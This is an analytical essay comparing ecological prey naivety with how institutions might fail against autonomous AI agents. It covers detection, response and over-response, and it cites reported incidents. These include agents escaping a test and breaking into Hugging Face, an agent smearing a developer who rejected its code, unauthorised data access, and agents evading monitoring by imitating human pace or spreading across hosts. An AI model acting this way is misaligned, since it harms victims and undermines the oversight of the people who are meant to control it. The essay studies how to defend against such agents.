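# Whether Human Institutions Would Be Naive Toward Novel AI Agents

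## What it means for an institution to be naive

Prey naivety is an animal's failure to defend itself against a predator because neither it nor its ancestors have met anything like that predator. Ecologists use the idea to explain why introduced predators such as cats, rats and foxes have done so much damage to wildlife in Australia and on islands. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, is a standard example. It evolved without mammalian predators, nests on the ground and makes mating calls that predators can easily trace. *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World* (Carthey and Blumstein, 2018) put its surviving population at 126 birds.

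Human institutions also defend themselves mostly against threats they have already faced. Police forces, courts, banks and computer-security teams built their routines around human offenders. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal using tools such as a browser, code or accounts, could cause harm that no human ordered. Would institutions do as badly against such an agent as the kakapo did against the cat? The comparison is useful only if we specify what goes wrong in the animal case, because "naivety" covers several different failures.

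### The levels of naivety

Early work treated prey as either naive or not. In 2007 the ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman replaced this with three levels of naivety, defined by the stage at which the prey's defence fails.

Level 1 is recognition failure, in which the prey does not treat the predator as a threat. Grey squirrels, introduced to Britain and Ireland from North America, behave this way toward the pine marten, a native tree-climbing carnivore. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape-scale biological control of established invasive vertebrates* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment in which researchers put marten scent on feeders at 20 Irish sites and filmed the animals that came. Native red squirrels cut their visits by up to 92% for 48 hours, and those that came spent 17.2% of their time on the lookout, up from 4.3%.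 Grey squirrels fed as before, and their visits rose by 36% on average, though with large differences between sites.

In that example the prey is the newcomer and the predator is native, so naivety is a property of the pair of species rather than of either one. The same animal can even be an unfamiliar predator to one species and naive prey to another. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* (2019) reports that native clams failed to recognise a recently arrived crab, while the crab recognised one of its native predators but defended itself badly. When the researchers tethered crabs in the field, predators ate all the newcomers within 24 hours, but only one crab from each of two longer-established species.

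Level 2 is inappropriate response, in which the prey knows it is in danger but uses a defence that suits a different enemy. *Olfactory cues and the value of information* (Bleicher, Ylönen and colleagues, 2018) gives the kakapo as the best example, since it recognises a cat as a predator but stares it down instead of fleeing. Carthey and Blumstein mention prey that freeze when a predator hunts by scent, which helps against a hunter that watches for movement but does not hide the prey's smell.

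Level 3 is ineffective response, where the prey has the right kind of defence but the predator overcomes it. Twining and colleagues describe how island foxes in California soon changed the hours when they were active after golden eagles colonised their range, but the eagles still drove the population down.

Bleicher and colleagues doubt that level 3 is naivety at all, and they have a point. Twining and colleagues include in it animals whose build leaves them nowhere to hide. A grey squirrel weighs about twice as much as a red one, so it probably cannot use the small cavities and thin branch ends where a marten cannot follow. Level 3 therefore combines lack of practice with lack of capacity, and learning can fix only the lack of practice.

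Carthey and Banks (2014) later considered extending the three-level scheme in *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions*, and Carthey and Blumstein credit that review with a fourth level, over-response, in which prey defend themselves too much. An animal that hides longer than it needs to loses feeding time, which can hurt it even if the predator never catches it.

### Cues and prior experience

Prey detect most predators through cues, the observable signs that distinguish a threat from its background. The theory of naivety assumes that unfamiliar predators give off unfamiliar cues. *Novel predators emit novel cues* (Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues, 2017) was the first direct test of this assumption in mammals. Australia's native mammalian predators are marsupials, whose line split from that of placental mammals such as cats and foxes about 160 million years ago. The study compared airborne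 chemicals from the urine, droppings and bedding of four placental and three marsupial predators in Australia. The two groups differed on all three, most sharply in urine. No single compound accounted for more than 2.6% of the difference between any two groups, so there was no one "predator smell" for prey to recognise. Dingoes and domestic dogs, which interbreed, smelled alike. Because the study measured chemistry and not behaviour, new cues remain a plausible but unproven cause of naivety.

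Prey may detect a cue and still not react. Carthey and colleagues draw on detection theory, which treats how well an animal can distinguish cues and how readily it acts on them as separate questions. An animal's readiness to act depends on how harmful it is to miss a predator compared with fleeing from nothing. The researchers also predict that prey should be most easily fooled if their old enemies were very easy to tell from harmless animals, because such prey never needed to react to anything ambiguous.

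Prey that have no direct experience of a predator generalise from enemies they already know. Carthey and Blumstein describe two ways of doing so. Prey may recognise an archetype, meaning a group of predators that the same set of defences works against. Or they may react to a general sign of danger, such as large forward-facing eyes or the chemical traces of digested meat; some fear whatever is new. An animal that recognises a familiar archetype has a defence that works, and mainly risks overreacting. One that perceives only "danger" may use a defence suited to a different predator, which leads to level 2 or level 3.

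An animal may lack defences against a predator even if its species evolved alongside it. The red swamp crayfish and the largemouth bass share an evolutionary history, yet Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, found that crayfish from fish-free farms ignored water that smelled of bass, while wild crayfish spent about 80% of the trial hiding. Martin then tethered 25 of each kind along the shores of five lakes. After a day, about 45% of the wild crayfish and 15% of the farmed ones were still alive. Martin concedes that farmed crayfish may also differ from wild ones in diet or health, but the result fits the view that each animal has to learn some of its defences.

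### How good the ecological evidence is

The best-known finding in this field is that alien predators have, on average, twice the impact of native ones on their prey. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* (Smith, Dickman and Banks, 2017) takes this figure from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies. Australian cases account for much of the difference. Smith and colleagues compared the pooled results with the impact of the black rat, an alien species, on a native lizard, the garden skink. They removed rats from four woodland sites in Sydney and left them at four others. After 18 months, they caught about half as many skinks per day where the rats remained, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The effect size, 0.92, was just above the range for native predators (0.40 to 0.91) and well below the range for alien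 ones (1.22 to 3.05). They explain this by prior experience, because Australian skinks have lived with native rats for a very long time and the defences that work against those rats also work against black rats.

Bandicoots, small marsupials that dig in suburban lawns at night, offer similar evidence. Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, surveyed householders beside Sydney's national parks and analysed 197 yards. Yards with dogs had fewer diggings than yards without pets, while cats made no difference. Most of the dogs slept indoors, so they were not simply chasing the bandicoots off. Dingoes reached Australia some 4,000 years ago and cats only about 150, which would explain why bandicoots recognise dogs as a threat but not cats. Householders' memories are weak evidence alone, but Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016), in *Does Historical Coexistence with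 Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, found that island bandicoots were naive to dogs, unlike their mainland relatives.

Experience can also fade. Smith and colleagues cite work in which prey lost the ability to recognise predators after 130 years of isolation, and other work in which prey regained it within one generation. The rapid recovery involved predators that the prey's ancestors had faced, such as the wolves that returned to Yellowstone, where elk still had a dormant defence. It therefore does not show how quickly prey learn to recognise a predator that is new to their whole lineage. The bandicoots' indifference to cats after 150 years suggests that this can be slow.

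The dispute is mostly about level 1. Some of the strongest evidence against simple recognition failure comes from researchers who helped build the theory. Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018), in *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, pooled 94 responses to predator cues and found that Australian mammals consistently treat foxes as a threat. The mammals also responded to cats, but in four of the seven available studies they did so by taking more risk. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (2023) goes further, reporting that small mammals around the world are about as wary of the scent of introduced mid-sized predators as of native ones, regardless of the time since first contact or how closely the newcomer is related to local predators. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (2024) finds the same for fox scent in particular. The evidence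 can be hard to interpret even for a single species. Carthey and colleagues cite bush rats both as ignoring dog droppings and as recognising the danger from dogs.

However, wariness of a scent measures recognition, and a wary animal can still die. Banks and colleagues conclude that failure to recognise foxes and cats does not explain Australia's losses, and that researchers should look at whether the responses are appropriate, which is a level 2 question. Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010) point out in *Predator-prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* that some prey defend themselves well against predators they have no history with, so novelty alone is a poor predictor of failure. The levels suggest where to look for failure in institutions, and the later ones may matter more than the first.

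### Institutions and novel AI agents

An institution is a standing organisation, or a body of rules that organisations apply, for dealing with recurring problems. Examples include a bank's fraud department and the criminal law.

A novel AI agent is an AI agent that causes harm no human ordered. It may still have a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, as long as the principal did not ask for the harm. If a fraudster tells an AI system to write ten thousand deceptive emails, the AI is a tool rather than a novel agent. The emails may be better and more numerous than before, but the fraudster still has a motive and a bank account and can be arrested, and institutions have centuries of experience with such people.

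Some cases fall in between, as when a criminal's agent goes well beyond its orders or a careless owner gives an agent a goal but no limits. The distinction depends on whether anybody ordered the particular harm. If a criminal asked for one stolen password and the agent went on to empty a hospital's accounts, the password theft is ordinary crime with a new tool, but emptying the accounts is something newer.

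### Testing an institution level by level

Researchers infer what a squirrel recognizes from its behavior at a feeder. Institutions leave better evidence, because their staff fill in forms, follow written procedures and record the time. Researchers can use this evidence to test for each level of naivety.

| Level | Example in prey | Question for an institution | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
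| 1. Recognition failure | Grey squirrels feed amid marten scent | Does it have a category for the threat? | Which forms, alerts or laws fit the case, and how staff logged the first one |
| 2. Inappropriate response | The kakapo stares down a cat | Does its standard response act on the threat's real weak points? | What the response takes away, and whether the agent depends on it |
| 3. Ineffective response | Island foxes change their hours and eagles still catch them | Does that response work in time? | Time from detection to containment, against the time the agent needs to move |
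| Over-response | Prey hide so long that they cannot feed | Does the defence cost more than the threat? | Losses from the defence beside losses from the agent |

South Island robins in New Zealand are an animal parallel to the first row. They give alarm calls for hunting birds but none for mammals, according to Predator Free NZ's *Thesis explores anti-predator adaptive behaviour*. An official whose incident form has no suitable box is in much the same position. Staff must also use the box when there is one. If a manual mentions autonomous agents but the night shift files the first one under "customer error", the institution has still failed at level 1.

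The tests also need to compare how an institution handles the new threat with how it handles a familiar one, because naivety shows in the difference. The squirrel experiment is persuasive because red squirrels at the same kind of feeder did react. An institution that deals just as badly with ordinary human offenders has too few staff or poor procedures, and should not be called naive.

In a hypothetical case, a small company gives an AI agent a payment account and tells it to earn money by selling marketing data. The company goes bankrupt and nobody switches the agent off. The agent keeps renting servers from a hosting firm and pays the bills from its sales. When it runs short of data, it starts breaking into the customer databases of online shops. One shopkeeper traces the intrusion and complains to the hosting firm.

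At level 1, a clerk on the firm's abuse desk looks up the account, sees that it belongs to a registered company that has always paid on time, and closes the complaint. Nothing on the screen prompts the clerk to ask whether a person still runs the account.

At level 2, the clerk believes the shopkeeper. The firm threatens the customer with legal action and gives the former director's name to the police. The police find a bewildered woman who ordered nothing. A threat of prosecution works on people because they have something to lose in court. The firm has done nothing about the servers, passwords and money that the agent depends on.

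At level 3, the firm shuts down the servers. This is the right target, but the agent has meanwhile opened an account with a second host. Whether the same defence works depends on how fast the hosts act relative to the agent. Suppose the agent can open one new account a day, and each host takes two days to act on a complaint. Then it always has about two accounts running. If the hosts could act within six hours, each account would close before the next one opened, and the agent would have nothing left to run on (assuming it keeps no spare copy elsewhere).

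The hosts might then over-respond by suspending every account that a program manages without daily human attention. This would stop the agent, but it would also stop the overnight backups, payrolls and appointment systems of thousands of businesses, and the losses would far exceed anything the agent stole.

Institutions can fail at different levels over the same agent. The hosts may have reached level 3 while the police are still at level 2, and the official who wound up the bankrupt company may have failed at level 1 by never listing the agent among the company's assets.

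The mapping fits less well when it comes to how defenders learn. A prey species acquires a defence because individuals with the wrong habits die, or because each animal learns for itself, as Martin's crayfish apparently have to. Institutions write their defences down. The first hosting firm can describe the agent's habits and a procedure for handling them in two pages, and a firm that has never met the agent can adopt that procedure the following week. Unlike crayfish, people can also prepare before the first encounter. Both could shorten the adaptation lag, the time between a first encounter and a working defence. But bad procedures spread as easily as good ones, so if the first firm's remedy is an ineffective one, such as a sterner warning letter, other hosts will soon adopt it too.

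## The case that institutions would be naive

Most of the people who expect institutions to be naive toward AI agents work in or near security. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *Signals in the Noise*. They studied how open-source intelligence (the systematic use of publicly available information) could help detect loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective direction and regaining control is costly or impossible. They interviewed 14 specialists and describe a rogue agent as "a fundamentally novel category of threat actor".

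In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, see a "blind spot in existing security doctrines" because defence planners think about states and other human groups, not about a powerful AI system that directs itself.

The argument has three premises:

1. Institutions classify threats by human actor (states, criminals, insiders, activists) and expect human motives, a human pace and human limits.
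2. An AI agent that acts without human orders breaks each of these expectations.
3. Defences built around the expectations will therefore miss such an agent, or misfire against it.

### The human attacker in security standards

Security standards show how much defenders assume that attackers are human. Organisations can warn each other about attacks using a common format called STIX. OASIS (2025), the standards body that publishes it, suggests 13 labels for the type of attacker. Twelve describe people or human organisations, such as criminals, spies, terrorists and nation states, and the last is "unknown". An "insider" is by definition a person. The suggested motives include revenge, ideology and personal gain. OASIS explains that motives matter to a defender because, for example, a vandal who wants notoriety may attack fiercely and then lose interest.

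The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* divides threats into adversaries, accidents, structural failures and environmental events such as floods. Assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets, but for the other categories they rate only the range of effects. An agent that breaks into databases is software, so an assessor could classify it as a structural failure, like a worn-out disk drive, and never ask what it can do or what goal it is pursuing.

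Classifying the agent as an "adversary" causes a different problem, because NIST tells assessors not to expect an attack from adversaries who are not targeting their organisation. Bollinger and colleagues imagine an escaped agent that takes computing power wherever it can, and whose victims are incidental. Nearly every organisation could truthfully report that no such agent was targeting it, and so conclude that it should not expect an attack.

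Even writers who consider AI agents tend to assume that hostile aims come from people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes automated actors in its list of attackers, but gives their motive as "Whatever the operator's is". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns of attacks that spread faster than people can respond, but its attacker is a skilled person who wants money and is short of labour. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems that let users limit what their agents may do. The adversaries in those systems include outside data, third-party tools, the agent's provider and a "benign but fallible" agent, but not an agent with aims of its own.

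These choices may be reasonable, since criminals who use AI are a real and familiar problem. The first premise is also too broad, because NIST does cover non-human threats, although its categories don't include a non-human adversary.

### Where an agent departs from the human pattern

| Expectation | How defenders use it | How an AI agent could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | They predict targets and persistence from greed, ideology or a grudge | Harm may be a side effect of a harmless goal |
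| Fatigue | They look for working hours and expect campaigns to last weeks or months | It needs no rest and could gather resources within hours |
| Numbers | They map a group's members, suppliers and contacts | It can run as many copies as its computing power allows |
| Location | They trace the attacker to a place with police and courts | Its copies can run with several hosting firms at once |
| Fear of punishment | They threaten prosecution or retaliation | It may have nothing that a court could take away |

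The evidence is better for some of these than for others. On motive, several specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed discussed a real case in which an agent was trying to get its code accepted into a software project, as it had been assigned to do. When a developer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage his reputation. An analyst choosing from the STIX list of motives would probably pick "revenge". But revenge implies a grudge against one person, whereas an agent that was removing an obstacle might do the same to the next reviewer.

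The absence of fatigue is the weakest clue that an actor is an AI agent. Investigators noticed one agent because it worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. But all three specialists who assessed timing as a clue thought it unreliable, because an agent could keep office hours or split a long task into steps at an ordinary pace. Imitating people would slow the agent somewhat, though, and give defenders more time.

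The number of people involved in an attack matters partly because human attackers depend on one another. They often buy stolen passwords and tools in criminal markets, where investigators can see the trade. One specialist pointed out that an agent could carry out every step itself, leaving no trade for investigators to see. He also suggested that a copy of a model inside an organisation could pass information to a copy outside.

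An agent is partly tied to a physical location, because its model has to run on somebody's hardware. A few cloud providers host the most capable models, and Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for agents. Watching that traffic helps less against an agent that runs entirely on its own machine.

Generous and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled AI system may not respond to threats of punishment the way a human adversary would. One specialist in the other study was less sure and likened an AI system's avoidance of shutdown to a criminal's fear of prison.

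### Missing the threat or misjudging it

The claim that institutions would be naive can mean either that they would not see the threat at all (level 1) or that they would see it but use tools made for human offenders (level 2). Supporters often conflate the two. Generous and colleagues, for example, describe a blind spot, which suggests level 1, but much of their argument concerns deterrence, a level 2 problem.

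Bollinger and colleagues illustrate level 1 with a hypothetical defence ministry that puts an AI agent in charge of military supplies. To improve efficiency, the agent reroutes deliveries according to its own assessments, and it gives plausible explanations when officers ask. Six months later, units at the front run short of supplies during combat. Everyone knows the agent is there, but nobody recognises its actions as a threat. No alarm goes off because nobody has broken in. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, includes steps such as reconnaissance and initial access, but the ministry has already given this agent its access.

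*AI Security Priorities* (2026) offers an example closer to level 2. Organisations usually give little access to outsiders such as customers, because there are many of them, and wide access to a few trusted insiders. AI agents inside a company can be numerous and also have wide access. A security team may fully accept that these agents are dangerous and still have only the controls designed for outsiders and for trusted insiders, neither of which suits them.

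The two versions predict different incident records. If institutions fail at level 1, there should be no alert, or an alert that staff closed as a malfunction or routine activity. Discovery should come late, often through damage or an outside complaint. Once somebody recognises the agent, ordinary measures such as cancelling its passwords should work. If institutions fail at level 2, the alarm should come early, but the institution would then waste effort on a search for the culprit, legal warnings and perhaps sanctions while the agent kept its access.

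Levels 1 and 2 also call for different remedies. Teaching staff to recognise rogue agents would help with level 1 but do little for level 2, which needs new procedures. Generous and colleagues propose remedies of both kinds. They want disciplined monitoring, including the study of rogue AI on a machine cut off from all networks, and dedicated teams that are ready before an escape. They also want more secrecy, because developers currently train AI systems on published accounts of how defenders detect malicious behaviour, which Generous and colleagues liken to giving an adversary one's war plans.

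### The cost of suspicion

Supporters also point to incentives. A useful AI agent looks like a customer, an employee or ordinary software, and institutions lose money when they treat any of these as an enemy. According to Bollinger and colleagues, to escape notice an agent "needs only to look normal". It can browse at a human pace, pass checks meant to exclude bots, and use the same administrative tools as a legitimate security tester.

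Suppose a hosting firm has a million accounts run by AI agents, of which 100 are harmful. Its test catches 90% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The firm will flag 90 harmful accounts and 9,999 useful ones. Suspending them all makes sense only if a harmful agent does more than 111 times as much damage as suspending a useful account does. The firm itself has even less incentive to suspend them, because it loses the customers while most of the damage from harmful agents falls on others.

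Acting on suspicion can also become harder over time. The specialists reported that as an agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and let it make decisions they never meant to delegate. Meanwhile the organisation rearranges its work around the agent, so switching it off becomes more disruptive. A manager who raises doubts has to question a system that appears successful and that they may have chosen themselves.

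This argument explains well why an institution might fail, but the failure would not always be naivety. Banks face the same trade-off with human fraudsters, who also look like customers. The argument supports the naivety view only where agents are harder than human offenders to tell from legitimate users, or where suspecting them does more harm. If institutions, like prey, are most easily fooled when their past enemies were easy to spot, a fraud department should do better against AI agents than an office whose past enemies all had to break in.

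### Does the conclusion follow?

The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. A defender can often stop an intruder without knowing what it is, because cancelling a password locks out people and programs alike. One specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that the teams who watch company networks do not record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this does not help them stop the breach. A supporter could call this a failure of recognition, but it could equally mean that the missing category does no harm. It is hard to tell which without such records.

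A threat can be new to a framework and still be detectable. Bollinger and colleagues themselves list 12 kinds of observable trace. The specialists trust two signs most: work far more thorough than the task requires, and great skill used on a trivial target. Bollinger and colleagues also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. *AI Security Priorities* adds that most work on defending against AI attackers would help even if no human directed the attack.

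However, a disagreement among the specialists gives the third premise some support. One recommended anomaly detection, which flags any departure from normal activity, as the best way to catch a threat nobody has seen before. Others said its record is mixed and human-written descriptions of known threats have worked better. If they are right, the defenders' best tools are the ones that depend most on prior experience.

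The categories are also easy to change, though getting staff to use a new label under pressure is harder. OASIS lets users add their own labels, and NIST presents its list as a starting point that organisations should adapt.

The term "threat actor" is a further difficulty. Bollinger and colleagues warn that it risks treating AI systems as persons, and say they use it only because it gives them a structured vocabulary. This warning also affects the argument that institutions would be naive. By their account, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine repair in December 2025, deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. Calling this a software failure, restoring the service and restricting the agent's permissions would have been a good response. If an agent instead plans, hides and protects itself much as a human intruder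 does, much of what defenders know about human intruders should apply. The naivety argument is strongest for agents between these two cases, which adapt to defences like an adversary but have no motive an investigator would recognise.

Practitioners disagree about how large that gap is. One called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful" and likened a rogue agent to an alien invasion. Others would adapt the existing methods, and Bollinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They wrote in June 2026, when they knew of no confirmed case of a rogue agent, so their argument rests on interviews and reasoning. AI companies disclosed real break-ins by agents later that summer.

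### What would count against the view

Four observations would weaken the case:

- Staff who meet a novel AI agent for the first time raise the alarm about as quickly as they do for a human intruder. This would count against level 1.
- Their first steps take away the agent's passwords, money and computing power, without waiting for a human culprit. This would count against level 2.
- Staff who mistake the agent for a malfunction or an ordinary hacker contain it as fast as those who identify it correctly. The missing category would then hardly matter.
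- Institutions fail against agents no more often than against human offenders of similar skill. This would point to poor defences in general.

The agent's skill matters in all four, because catching a clumsy agent is weak evidence of how an institution would handle a capable one.

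## The case that human foresight and learning break the analogy

The kakapo could not learn about cats before the first one came ashore, but people have been discussing dangerous AI for decades. They also build the AI systems, can study them in laboratories, and can warn each other without first being attacked. If these advantages are as large as they look, the comparison with prey is more misleading than helpful.

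The case rests on three claims. The first, foresight, is that people named the threat in advance, so institutions will recognise it and prepare. The second, transfer, is that defences built for other threats also work against AI agents. The third, fast learning, is that everyone learns from one incident, including institutions the agent never touched. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

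### Foresight and sleepwalk bias

The warnings are old. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces them to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. They have also reached politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech to the EU parliament that echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI".

Developers can also examine an AI model in ways that no animal can examine a predator. Matthew Barnett lists several in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Developers can run the model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the rest.

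Stefan Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert a revolution. Schubert thinks this "sleepwalk bias" arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen unless somebody acts. The story of the defence ministry whose AI agent misroutes supplies for six months may reflect this bias, because the officers in it never learn to check.

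Barnett thinks many stories about AI risk depend on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He rejects it for three reasons: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI will improve visibly over years, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He pointed to the hearings, summits and open letters of 2023, which came when AI had done little harm. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States will adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

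Barnett also describes a disagreement that later events have partly tested. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn published a scenario in which AI models cause several incidents, including the hacking of a large computing cluster, and the public forgets them as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Schubert replied that people would react far more strongly, because they understand oil spills but not a new technology that grows more powerful every year.

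In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers and policy analysts had warned of such an incident for years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down risky models. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In October, about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

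The polls do not show how much of this concern came from the incident, but Schubert's forecast has clearly done better than Hobbhahn's. Barnett's is still unresolved. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September there was no consensus on what to do and that the president opposed regulation.

Barnett himself worries that lawmakers will act hastily and badly. His example is a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even where nobody infringed a copyright, and may have discouraged encryption research. In the ecologists' terms, he is confident about level 1 but worried about level 2 and over-response.

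Supporters of the naivety view reply that specialists can know things the rest of their institution does not. A report that only the policy department has read does not help an analyst on the night shift. *Warning Shots* gives the historical example of most Americans being vaguely aware of the Soviet Union's bombs and missiles, which did not register deeply until the Sputnik satellite went up in 1957. The specialists' knowledge also has gaps. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing loss of control and very little on what to do once it has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that the institute's 2025 exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind AI models' capabilities.

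Specialists do sometimes get lawmakers' attention. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that one researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill. But a resignation over safety fears is more newsworthy than most technical reports.

### Why heeded warnings look false

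If engineers heed a warning that a dam will fail and repair the dam, it holds, and the warning seems to have been wrong. Such a prediction is self-defeating. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that in some cases no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a government acts only if forecasters put the risk of a disaster above 50%, and that the risk is 10% if it acts and 80% if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% prompts action and proves far too high, while a forecast of 10% prompts none and proves far too low. Forecasters can avoid the problem with a conditional prediction that puts the risk at 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Schubert suspects that unconditional predictions are more effective, though, because everyone knows that somebody will do something.

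Self-defeating predictions also distort the historical record in two directions. Imagine 100 warnings, of which 60 concern real dangers. Institutions act on 50 of the real dangers and ignore the other ten, or one in six. Their action prevents 45 disasters, so 15 still happen, five despite action and ten after institutions ignored the warning. Somebody who looks only at outcomes sees 85 warnings that no disaster followed and wrongly concludes that most warnings are false. Somebody who studies only the 15 disasters finds that institutions ignored the warning in two-thirds of them and wrongly concludes that institutions usually ignore real dangers.

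The second mistake supports Schubert's view that people expect too much sleepwalking. But his supporters would also be wrong to count all 85 quiet outcomes as successes, because 40 of those dangers never existed. Readers who commented on his essay offered counterexamples. The First World War broke out after a crisis that lasted more than a month, and many of the Titanic's lifeboats left part-empty although the ship took over two and a half hours to sink. Schubert answered that sleepwalking does occur, but less often than people think. Another reader wanted a representative sample of past warnings, but conceded that it would be hard to assemble. For AI agents, it would be more practical to compare institutions that heeded a warning with similar ones that did not.

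Schubert later added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster comes too fast, it is hard to observe, it seems less pressing than other concerns, conflict or free-riding hinders the response, or the problem is technically harder than it looked. He named human-level AI as a possible example of a hard-to-observe disaster. Conflict is also present. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resists slowing AI development for fear that China will gain an advantage. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a weaker reason for optimism about AI agents than about slower and more visible dangers.

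### The missing fire alarm

Even a visible danger may not move people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each student looked to the others to judge whether this was an emergency, while the others were trying to look calm.

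Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes the danger common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expects no such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. He writes that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Experts may not see AGI coming either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

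Barnett answers that Yudkowsky imagined a small team building AGI in a basement, with almost no effect on the outside world until the end. AI has instead developed in public, and governments started to respond early.

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives each of them some support, since politicians did respond but people still argued about what they had seen. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the claim that the agents went rogue and blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. *Humanity in the Age of AI* cites two critics of the broader warnings, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, who believe that talk of an AI takeover distracts the public from the power of technology companies.

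Yudkowsky's argument, however, applies more to preparing for an intrusion than to responding to one. A bank can lock an intruder out without deciding whether AGI is near, but a manager who wants to prepare has to ask for money to fight something that colleagues may consider science fiction. People respond to fire alarms because they practised as children, as one reader of the essay noted, and institutions could practise as well.

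### Whether old defences are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) focus less on foresight than on whether the analogy applies to AI. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", as the comparison with prey does. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords, to show where defences should go. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse will not work reliably. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and none of them depends on who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar defences, along with existing financial controls and safety rules, to help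 against an AI system that acts against its user's wishes.

Their broader policy is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. To limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail, they suggest acting beforehand with measures such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they criticise "the false comfort of prediction", so their case could hold even if Barnett is wrong about foresight.

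The events of July 2026 were mixed evidence for this view. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Hugging Face said it had detected and contained the agent, which suggests ordinary defences can work. But Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that an AI system must prove itself on unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail. Such tests offer less protection if an agent can do damage during them.

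In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe how better software and rewards for reporting flaws brought computer worms under control. But they concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders therefore could not simply reuse old defences and had to adapt them after early attacks had done damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Narayanan sounded more confident about readiness for catastrophic risks in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, saying that there was work to do but "we're on track".

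### Learning from one incident

The best evidence for fast learning comes from Anthropic. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own models, and that it found three incidents in which they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. Bandicoots do not re-examine their past encounters when a fox appears in the next valley. Still, the three incidents had already happened, and Anthropic found them only after the disclosure gave it a reason to look. Without that warning, they could have gone unrecognised for much longer.

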